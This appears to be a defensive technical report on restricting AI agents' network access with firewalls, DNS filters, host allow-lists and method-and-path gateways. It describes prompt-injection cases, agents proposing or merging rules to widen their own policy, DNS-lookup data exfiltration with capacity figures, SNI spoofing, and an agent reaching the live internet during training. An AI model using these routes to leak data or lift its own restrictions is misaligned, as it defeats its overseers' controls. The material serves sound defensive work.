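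Deny rules copied from written policies can block access that the policies grant. Sarghaleh (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, had one person (the author) and three language models turn explicit restrictions from five public policies into deny clauses. Between 50% and 70% of the clauses that faithfully transcribed a restriction were wrong, because a restriction in a document usually applies only to its own section, while another section grants the same access to somebody else. Since a deny rule overrides every allow rule, the unchecked clauses would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access the policies granted. The person made this mistake as well as the models, so clauses from either source need to be tested against requests that should succeed.

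### Letting the agent propose a rule

The agent knows exactly which request it needs, because the gateway has just refused it. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional OpenShell feature built on this:

1. OpenShell refuses a request and returns status 403 with the host, program, method and path, plus directions for proposing a change.
2. The agent submits a draft rule to a local address that exists only inside the sandbox.
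3. A developer reviews the draft from outside the sandbox and approves or rejects it.
4. If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the rule without a restart and the agent tries again.

In NVIDIA's example, the agent asks to send PUT requests to paths under one repository's docs folder. A developer who finds a draft rule too broad can reject it with a reason, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", and the agent uses that reason to draft a narrower one. OpenShell can also draft rules itself from refused requests, which it groups by host, port and program.

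An agent that has accepted a planted instruction will propose the rule the attacker needs and may give a convincing reason for it. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to judge the structured rule and treat the agent's explanation as supporting context. The procedure also leaves unused rules in place, because agents ask for access they lack but never ask an administrator to remove a rule they no longer use.

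According to that documentation, the feature never grants access automatically. OpenShell contributor zredlined (2026) proposed an exception in a pull request opened on 22 May. A prover, a program that formally analyzes what a policy permits, would compare the policy with and without the new rule. If it found no new risk, OpenShell would approve the rule in about a second. Otherwise, a person would decide. The proposed list of risks included access to the internal addresses where cloud platforms give out credentials. NVIDIA now lists a policy prover among OpenShell's components. Such a program can establish that a rule opens none of the kinds of access on its list, but not whether the task requires the rule. It might rate a rule for commenting in mallory/notes as no riskier than the one for acme/widgets.

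### Testing a policy

However the administrator drafts the rules, they need testing with requests that should fail and requests that should succeed. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted sandboxes, runs such tests before each agent starts. Some probes attempt a forbidden operation directly, while others try to get around the restriction, for example by connecting to a raw IP address or an unusual port. Others check that permitted operations still work. If a required probe gives the wrong result, the researchers replace the sandbox. Their network rules cover only domains, but the same kinds of probes would suit rules on methods and paths.

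For the triage agent, the administrator could keep a file of requests with their expected outcomes and run it whenever the policy changes. Replaying old traffic adds a second check:

```
for each (request, expected) in the test file:
    if decide(request, new_policy) != expected:
        reject new_policy

for each request in last month's log:
    before = decide(request, old_policy)
    after  = decide(request, new_policy)
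    if before != after:
        show the request to the reviewer
```

The first loop should include a merge, a deletion and a comment in another repository. The second lets a reviewer see how a changed wildcard affects real requests, which is much easier than working it out from the pattern. Both loops compare decisions without sending any requests. An end-to-end test that sends requests should use a mock GitHub API, so that a DELETE the gateway wrongly allows destroys no real data.

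Testing can also identify rules that the agent doesn't need. *Aletheia* (2026) extracts permissions from the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, then runs the agent in two sandboxes, one with all of those permissions and one that is restricted. If the agent does equally well without a permission, the permission is probably unnecessary. Aletheia has to account for overlaps, because deleting a permission may not remove the access it grants. If the triage policy had a separate rule for reading comments, deleting it would change nothing, since the rule for reading everything below /issues/ covers the same requests.

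### Finding out why a request failed

A blocked agent usually receives status 403, which GitHub also returns when a token lacks permission. Someone who mistakes the gateway's 403 for GitHub's may issue a more powerful token, which weakens GitHub's own controls and doesn't unblock the agent. In NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, Claude Code reads the sandbox's log and correctly explains that the network policy blocked its push and that no token would change this.

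NVIDIA describes repairing a policy as a loop in which the administrator watches the log for refusals, downloads the current policy, edits it, uploads it and checks that the new revision has loaded. Network rules can change while the agent runs, but file and process restrictions stay fixed until somebody recreates the sandbox.

According to Docker's documentation, a change to an organization's policy takes up to five minutes to reach developers' machines. It then applies to the next request. An agent that sends one request a second could therefore send 300 under a mistaken rule after the administrator has withdrawn it. In an emergency, it is quicker to stop the agent or revoke its token.

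The log is worth checking even when nobody complains. Docker lets administrators export the decision on each sandbox request to a company's security monitoring system. A run of refused requests to one new path probably means the agent's software has changed. Refused requests to many unrelated paths are more likely to come from a confused agent or a planted instruction, and adding allow rules until the refusals stop would be the wrong response.

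### Asking a person to approve

Some requests are too rare or too risky for a standing rule, so the gateway can prompt a person to approve them. In Docker's scheme, an administrator can require approval for a whole policy. The sandbox then blocks the agent's first request to a permitted destination and prompts the developer. Once the developer approves, later requests succeed. The organization's rules still apply, so approving api.github.com doesn't give the agent access to the merge endpoint if the company allows only comments.

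However, the approval covers the destination and persists on the developer's machine. A developer who approves the triage agent's first comment on Monday won't be asked about the 400 comments it posts on Friday. Removing an approval requires a deny rule. This procedure checks whether an agent should use a service at all, but it doesn't replace reviewing what the agent does there.

OpenShell gives the reviewer more detail. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a prompt that shows the host, port and program, and the method and path if available. But the reviewer can approve every pending request with one key and a confirmation, and a tired reviewer is likely to do so. Destroying the sandbox erases the approvals.

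Three sources give good evidence that people tire of these prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people, too few for a precise rate, and found that only three read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User approval contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had let the agent proceed without asking and 31 in which the prompt didn't make the effect clear.

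One response is to ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The paper adds that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly, so safety still depends on getting the rules right.

A second model can also review requests for the person. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer decides on actions that would otherwise wait for the user, including blocked network requests, but doesn't widen the agent's standing permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant prompts and a model they have little control over. Such reviewers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent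 Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

A better prompt would offer a lasting rule with a narrow scope. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated boundary, such as one folder. Its users chose lasting permissions of this kind 3.5 times as often as users of the ordinary prompt. A gateway could replace "always allow api.github.com" with "POST comments in acme/widgets until this session ends", which still takes one click but allows much less.

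### Who may change the rules

An agent that can change its own policy can lift its own restrictions, so the policy file and the gateway's management commands should be kept outside the sandbox, as they are in OpenShell. OpenShell's agents can read the policy and propose additions, but the commands that approve those additions run on the host.

An agent may also be able to change its own policy indirectly, which is easy to overlook. Many teams keep configuration in a repository and deploy it automatically after each merge. If the coding agent for acme/widgets can push to the repository that contains its policy, it can add a rule and wait for the deployment. The administrator should move the policy to a repository the agent can't write to, or require a person to review changes to that file.

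Developers can also widen a policy, perhaps to unblock a stuck agent before a deadline. Docker's enforced organization policies prevent this, but developers can still add deny rules on their own machines.

Using another agent to maintain the rules gives planted instructions another way to spread. In NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial, the reader copies the sandboxed agent's explanation of a refusal into a second agent on the laptop, which helps to update the policy. If the sandboxed agent has accepted a planted instruction, its explanation may contain one for the second agent, which has the access that the first lacks. Copying the gateway's log entry instead is safer, but the sandboxed agent chose the path in that entry and could have put an instruction there too. The person should therefore read the finished rule before loading it.

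## Comparison with firewalls, DNS filters and host allow-lists

Path rules take time to write and keep correct, so an administrator might prefer to control only where the triage agent can connect. Firewalls, DNS filters and host allow-lists, which security engineers call network egress controls, all do this without decrypting anything, so they need no private certificate authority. Each checks a different part of the connection, which determines what it can stop.

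### IP addresses and ports

A traditional firewall compares each packet's destination address and port with its rules. *Layer 4 Policies*, part of the manual for Cilium, a program that controls network traffic on Kubernetes, gives an example that lets a web crawler connect to the 256 addresses starting at 192.0.2.0, but only over TCP port 80. For the triage agent, the administrator would allow port 443 on GitHub's addresses.

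Microsoft warns customers who host agents on its cloud that GitHub and the large package registries use large address ranges that change often, and that an outdated list breaks the agent. It offers a setting that sends traffic for such hosts through Microsoft's own network while the customer updates the firewall. The agent keeps working, but those connections bypass the customer's firewall.

An address rule can also allow too much. Many websites use a content delivery network, which serves thousands of customers' sites from the same machines. If a permitted site is on one of these networks, the rule permits every other site at that address, which could include an attacker's.

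Port rules are most useful for shutting off whole protocols. Closing port 22, for example, blocks ordinary SSH and therefore most git pushes that don't use HTTPS. But GitHub also accepts SSH on port 443, at ssh.github.com, so a port rule can't block SSH completely.

### DNS filters

A DNS filter answers lookups only for permitted names. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describes a DNS proxy that checks each lookup against a list of exact names and patterns and refuses any that don't match. With such a filter, the triage agent could look up api.github.com but not mallory.example.

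Filtering DNS lookups doesn't stop a program that already has an IP address. A planted instruction can include the IP address 203.0.113.9, and a script can connect to it without a lookup. Cilium blocks such connections with a second kind of rule, toFQDNs. The DNS proxy records the addresses in each reply, and the rule allows connections only to addresses recorded for the permitted names.

With DNS-based rules, the administrator no longer has to maintain the list of addresses, but the firewall still compares addresses. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* warns that DNS-based rules share all the limitations of address rules. Similar rules in a Kubernetes proposal also can't distinguish two domains that share an address.

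The recorded addresses are only as reliable as the DNS server that supplied them. If the agent could send its lookups to an attacker's server, that server could reply that api.github.com is at 203.0.113.9, the address of the attacker's machine, which would then be permitted. Cilium's developers therefore strongly advise administrators to intercept only lookups sent to the cluster's own DNS service. DNS controls can also fail through misconfiguration. This apparently happened in September 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the live internet. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Grid* seems to describe this incident without naming the company.

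*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) compares support for host-name rules in the Kubernetes services of three cloud companies. Amazon's standard network rules can't match host names. Microsoft offers host-name matching through a paid add-on, which may slow down when one pod (a small group of containers) sends more than roughly 1,000 requests per second. Google's rules also match host names, but they handle at most 50 addresses for each name.

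### Data carried in a lookup

An agent can send data out through DNS without connecting to any outside host. It encodes the data as text in a domain name, such as `k5xw4zlm.mallory.example`, and looks up that name. The company's DNS server has no record of the name, so it queries the name server for mallory.example, which the attacker runs. The attacker reads the data from the name in the query. Only an ordinary lookup to the company's own server passes through the firewall between the agent and the network.

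A full host name can have up to 253 characters, in parts of at most 63 separated by dots. DNS ignores upper and lower case, so an agent can choose among 32 letters and digits, which gives 5 bits per character:

```
253 - 16 for ".mallory.example" - 3 more dots = 234 characters
234 characters × 5 bits = 1,170 bits, or about 146 bytes per lookup
1,000,000 bytes ÷ 146 bytes per lookup ≈ 6,800 lookups
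```

That is about a tenth of what a 2,000-character URL can carry, but a 40-character API key easily fits in a single lookup.

A DNS filter with a short list of allowed names stops an agent from leaking data through lookups, because it refuses the lookup before any outside server receives it. Published examples often leave lookups open, which is convenient in a demonstration because nothing breaks. Podala Narasimha's sample policy limits an agent's connections to DNS, a gateway and one language-model service, but it allows lookups for every name. The paper assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent, and such an attacker could use those lookups to steal data. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* has the same gap in an example that limits a program to GitHub.

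Narrowing it takes some care because programs on Kubernetes often try an internal form of a name first, such as `api.github.com.triage.svc.cluster.local`. On some common container images, a program whose internal lookup is refused stops before trying the real name. Cilium can instead reply that the internal name doesn't exist, and the program then tries the real one.

Wildcard host rules can reopen DNS lookups as a channel for leaking data. NVIDIA warns that a wildcard host in some OpenShell rules permits lookups for every matching name, and recommends exact names. The danger is greatest under domains where anyone can obtain a subdomain and receive its lookups.

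### Host names in proxy requests and TLS

A host allow-list usually takes the hostname from the client's CONNECT request or from SNI. The proxy described in agentgateway's *Egress proxy* can use either.

In tunnel mode, agentgateway accepts the CONNECT request, reads the SNI name and relays the encrypted connection if that name is on the list. It opens the tunnel before it checks the name, so a blocked program gets a TLS error. An agent could mistake this for a certificate problem and waste time trying to fix it. In route mode, agentgateway checks the CONNECT request itself and returns a 404 if the host isn't listed. Route mode can also require a password from the client, which tunnel mode can't.

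Agentgateway can read the method and path only in tunnel mode, and only when it terminates TLS. An administrator can limit decryption to selected host names, which would suit an agent that needs path rules for GitHub but only a host rule for a package registry.

A client can send a false SNI name. Cilium can limit a program to listed SNI names, but the example rule in its manual doesn't restrict the destination address. A program under that rule could connect to an attacker's server and send a permitted name, which the server could ignore. Adding a toFQDNs rule for the same host would restrict the address too. agentgateway's tunnel mode avoids the problem by connecting to the host named in the SNI, so a client that sends a false name reaches that host instead of the attacker's server.

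As with CONNECT, the client can name one site in SNI and another in the encrypted request, which works if both sites are on the same content delivery network. To guard against this kind of trick, developers of Apache Traffic Server, a proxy server, based a policy check on the Host header inside the request. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can't make this check.

A newer TLS extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real host name from the proxy. The client encrypts that name and puts a different one, normally belonging to the hosting network, in the SNI field. An allow-list refuses the connection if this outer name isn't listed, but a hostile client could hide a forbidden name behind a permitted one on the same network. The administrator can have the filter refuse connections that use the extension, or decrypt the traffic and check the host there.

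Microsoft Foundry, a service that runs customers' agents, has a host allow-list. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, sets one up for an agent that checks invoices. The policy denies connections by default and has one rule for a finance API and one for a vendor API. Each rule matches only a host name, not an HTTP method or path. In "Audit" mode the policy only records what it would have blocked, and in "Enforced" mode it blocks. The deny setting doesn't cover the connections Foundry itself needs. When Imam published the walkthrough in September, the feature was a preview that Microsoft didn't intend for production. In November, Microsoft described a further layer that uses Azure Policy to check how a company's teams have configured their agents' outbound rules.

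Cilium and agentgateway can filter on more than host names. agentgateway can apply HTTP rules to the traffic it decrypts. Cilium's rules can match methods and paths with regular expressions, but for GitHub they work only if something decrypts the traffic first. Cilium also has a pitfall similar to Docker's. If one rule allows a port and a similar rule adds HTTP conditions to it, the conditions have no effect.

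### Seven requests compared

Suppose the triage agent holds an owner's token, so GitHub's own permissions don't block any of its requests. The administrator also wants it to run GraphQL queries and fetch code with git, so every control has to leave api.github.com and github.com open. The method-and-path gateway has the agent's four rules, plus rules that allow POST on /graphql and the two requests in a git fetch. The body-aware gateway adds a rule that limits GraphQL operations to queries, and it searches comments for keys. Each column shows what one control does alone.

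| Request | IP and port rules | DNS filter | Host allow-list | Method-and-path gateway | Body-aware gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a page on an unlisted host | Refuse, unless it shares a permitted address | Refuse, unless the agent has the address | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Read issue 1347 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Delete the repository | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
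| Delete a comment with a GraphQL mutation | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Post a comment that contains a key | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse, if it recognizes the key |
| Push code with git over HTTPS | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Look up a name that contains data | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |

**Unlisted host.** Host rules work well for blocking requests to unlisted hosts, and path rules add nothing. The exceptions in the first two columns are the shared addresses and direct connections described above. The host allow-list is reliable only if the SNI name matches the actual destination or a proxy connects to the name it has checked.

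**Reading an issue.** This is the agent's job, so a control that refused it would be useless.

The request to delete the repository differs from the request to read an issue only in its method and path, and only the two gateways check those.

**GraphQL mutation.** The mutation has the same method and path as the permitted queries, so only the body-aware gateway can separate them.

The first four controls can't see the text of a comment or don't check it, so they can't detect a key in it. The body-aware gateway catches a key in a familiar format, but probably not one that the agent has encoded.

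A Git push goes to the same host as a fetch, but the gateways have no rule for the path that receives the code.

The firewall allows a DNS lookup that carries data to mallory.example, because it has to let the agent use its DNS server. The host allow-list and both gateways can't refuse the lookup either, because it never passes through an HTTP proxy. The DNS filter refuses it because mallory.example isn't on its list.

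### Using egress control and a gateway together

A firewall can close the last gap in the table. A program with proxy settings sends the host name to the gateway, which looks it up, so the agent's sandbox needs no DNS. The administrator can set the firewall to allow connections to the gateway's address and port and drop everything else, including DNS lookups. Programs that rely on transparent capture still need DNS, and the administrator should limit their lookups to the permitted names.

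The same firewall rule stops a script from bypassing the path rules by opening its own connection to GitHub. Egress control has to leave GitHub open for the agent to do its job, so the gateway allows some operations there and blocks others.

A firewall between the agent and the gateway doesn't limit where the gateway connects. agentgateway's example for inspecting all HTTPS traffic permits every destination until the administrator adds host names. If someone copied it unchanged, the agent could reach an attacker's server through the gateway despite the firewall. Egress rules on the gateway's own connections would block this. In Cilium, a gateway that serves only the triage agent's original job needs two such rules. One allows DNS lookups of only api.github.com, through the cluster's DNS service. The other, a toFQDNs rule, allows TCP connections on port 443 to the addresses those lookups return.

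This also limits an attacker who breaks into the gateway and finds the injected credentials, since the attacker can't easily send them anywhere except GitHub. However, the administrator has to maintain a second list. If the administrator later permits downloads from codeload.github.com at the gateway but forgets to update the Cilium policy, Cilium will refuse the gateway's lookup of that name and the downloads will fail.

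If the gateway is the agent's only route out, the agent also stops working whenever the gateway does. In promoting Agent Grid, which it announced on 17 November 2026, Microsoft argues that putting all of a company's agent traffic through one gateway creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure, while a separate gateway for every kind of connection multiplies the policies to maintain. Agent Grid instead enforces rules inside Azure's network, including rules on individual MCP tools. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument, and a network-wide service can also fail or contain mistakes. For one triage agent, an hour's outage does little harm, and a small gateway is easier to understand than a network-wide service.

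### The Kubernetes architecture

Podala Narasimha's design, published in October 2026, combines these controls for agents that repair running software. The agent's pod can reach its language model and a gateway but has no route to the Kubernetes API server, the component that starts and stops programs. To change anything, the agent calls a tool through the gateway. A separate tool server holds the credential and sends the request to the API server.

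The gateway in this design checks tool names and arguments instead of HTTP methods and paths. Suppose an attacker writes a line in a program's log that tells agents to free capacity by reducing the checkout service to zero copies. A rule on the scaling tool's name can't help, because the agent may have good reason to call that tool at other times. The gateway refuses this call because the number of copies is zero. A separate rule at the API server refuses the same change if the gateway is misconfigured, or if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway.

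Podala Narasimha rates each layer against ten threats. The network rules are rated as a primary defence against data theft, with the gateway in a supporting role. The gateway is a primary defence against misuse of a legitimate tool, a threat for which the network rules are not listed as a defence. These ratings fit the table above, but they are one author's judgment. The paper includes four worked attacks like the one in the log, but no test. It reports no attack rates, delays or costs, as Podala Narasimha acknowledges.

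The paper's sample policies show why tests would help. Besides the open DNS rule, the gateway policy has no rule allowing agents to scale in a development environment, so it refuses by default, even though the paper's own permissions table lets them do this automatically. An administrator would quickly discover the blocked scaling because work would stop, but the open DNS lookups would go unnoticed.

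### When a host list is enough

A host list is enough when the administrator would accept every operation that the agent can perform on the listed hosts. Those operations depend on the agent's credential as well as the host. For example, Imam's invoice agent only looks up vendors and payment records. A host rule is enough if its finance API key is read-only, but if the key can also approve payments, the agent needs a narrower key or a gateway that checks the path.

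Some services use different hosts for different operations. Python's package registry serves downloads from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, the two hosts in agentgateway's example, and accepts uploads at upload.pypi.org. An allow-list with only the first two hosts lets an agent install packages but not publish them. A similar restriction on GitHub would require path rules.

A host allow-list prevents data theft only if outsiders also cannot read what the agent sends to the listed hosts. According to its documentation, Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway*, a host-filtering proxy for a set of agent tools, blocks private data from going to an arbitrary address even after a prompt injection. This is true of unlisted hosts, but the default list includes GitHub and Google's APIs. An agent with an attacker's key could upload the data to the attacker's account on either, as happened with Anthropic's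 API.

Apache Magpie's proxy filters by host and doesn't intercept TLS. Its developers call filtering by path a job for "a different (heavier) tool". A host-only proxy is the sensible choice for many agents because it is easier to run correctly, works with programs that reject a private certificate authority, and doesn't let its operator read the traffic. It still needs some upkeep, because additions to its allow-list apply to every project that shares it. The developers therefore tell projects that need Apache's own hosts to run a second proxy on another port.

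The triage agent doesn't qualify if it has an owner's token. It comes closer with a fine-grained token limited to issues in acme/widgets, since the worst it could do then is delete comments, labels and milestones. A maintainer of a small project might reasonably accept that risk and skip the gateway.

### When no network access is better

Some agents don't need the network. An agent that reformats code, runs a project's tests or analyses a spreadsheet can work from files copied into its sandbox, with the necessary packages already installed. Removing network access takes one setting and leaves no rules to maintain. It's also the safest option for an agent that reads both confidential files and text from strangers, because any permitted host might offer a way to get data out.

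A sandbox meant to have no network access has to block DNS lookups too, because code that can't open a connection can still use lookups to communicate with anyone who owns a domain.

Most agents use a language model on someone else's servers, so the program that calls the model needs a connection. The administrator can run that program outside the sandbox and send only commands and files into the sandbox. Podala Narasimha's design does this. The sandboxes that run generated code normally have no external connections or tokens, while the agent's own pod can reach the model. The model's provider still receives whatever the agent includes in a prompt, and the paper lists this among its remaining risks.

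Even the triage agent could work offline. A scheduled job could fetch new issues into one folder, and the agent could write its replies to another. A second job would then check each reply's length and issue number before posting it. The agent would never send a request, so the owner wouldn't need the gateway. But the agent couldn't get anything the first job hadn't fetched, such as a source file that a reporter mentions. A gateway is a better fit for an agent whose next request depends on what it has just read.

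### What experiments have compared

The best way to measure what path rules add would be to run the same agent on the same tasks behind a host list, with and without path rules. Several experiments since mid-2025 come close to this, but none isolates the effect of rules on method and path.

The domain allow-lists that Lan and colleagues tested and the network rules in *Permission Denied* don't distinguish between operations on the same host. Red Hat's test of OpenShell used an unlisted server.

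Kodathala's experiments with aiAuthZ checked individual actions and measured ordinary work as well as attacks. But the rules applied to tool calls and their arguments, and most of the tests also relied on the caller's identity.

Podala Narasimha proposes an experiment that would come closer to measuring what path rules contribute. It would plant instructions in the logs, tickets and tool descriptions of a Kubernetes cluster, then measure attacks and completed tasks with no controls, with only prompt defences, with each layer alone and with all layers together. Another test would switch off the upper layers one at a time to see whether the lower ones still work on their own. But the gateway layer in that design includes authentication, argument rules, response filtering and rate limits, so even this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of path rules.

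A useful experiment for a method-and-path gateway would keep the model, token and host list the same and change only the path rules. A working gateway with no rule allowing DELETE will refuse DELETE requests, so the experiment would measure how the agent responds. An agent that can't delete a repository might give up, or it might reach a similar result through requests the rules allow, such as closing every issue. The rules might also stop it from finishing legitimate tasks. An administrator deciding whether to maintain the rules would want to know how often each of these happens.
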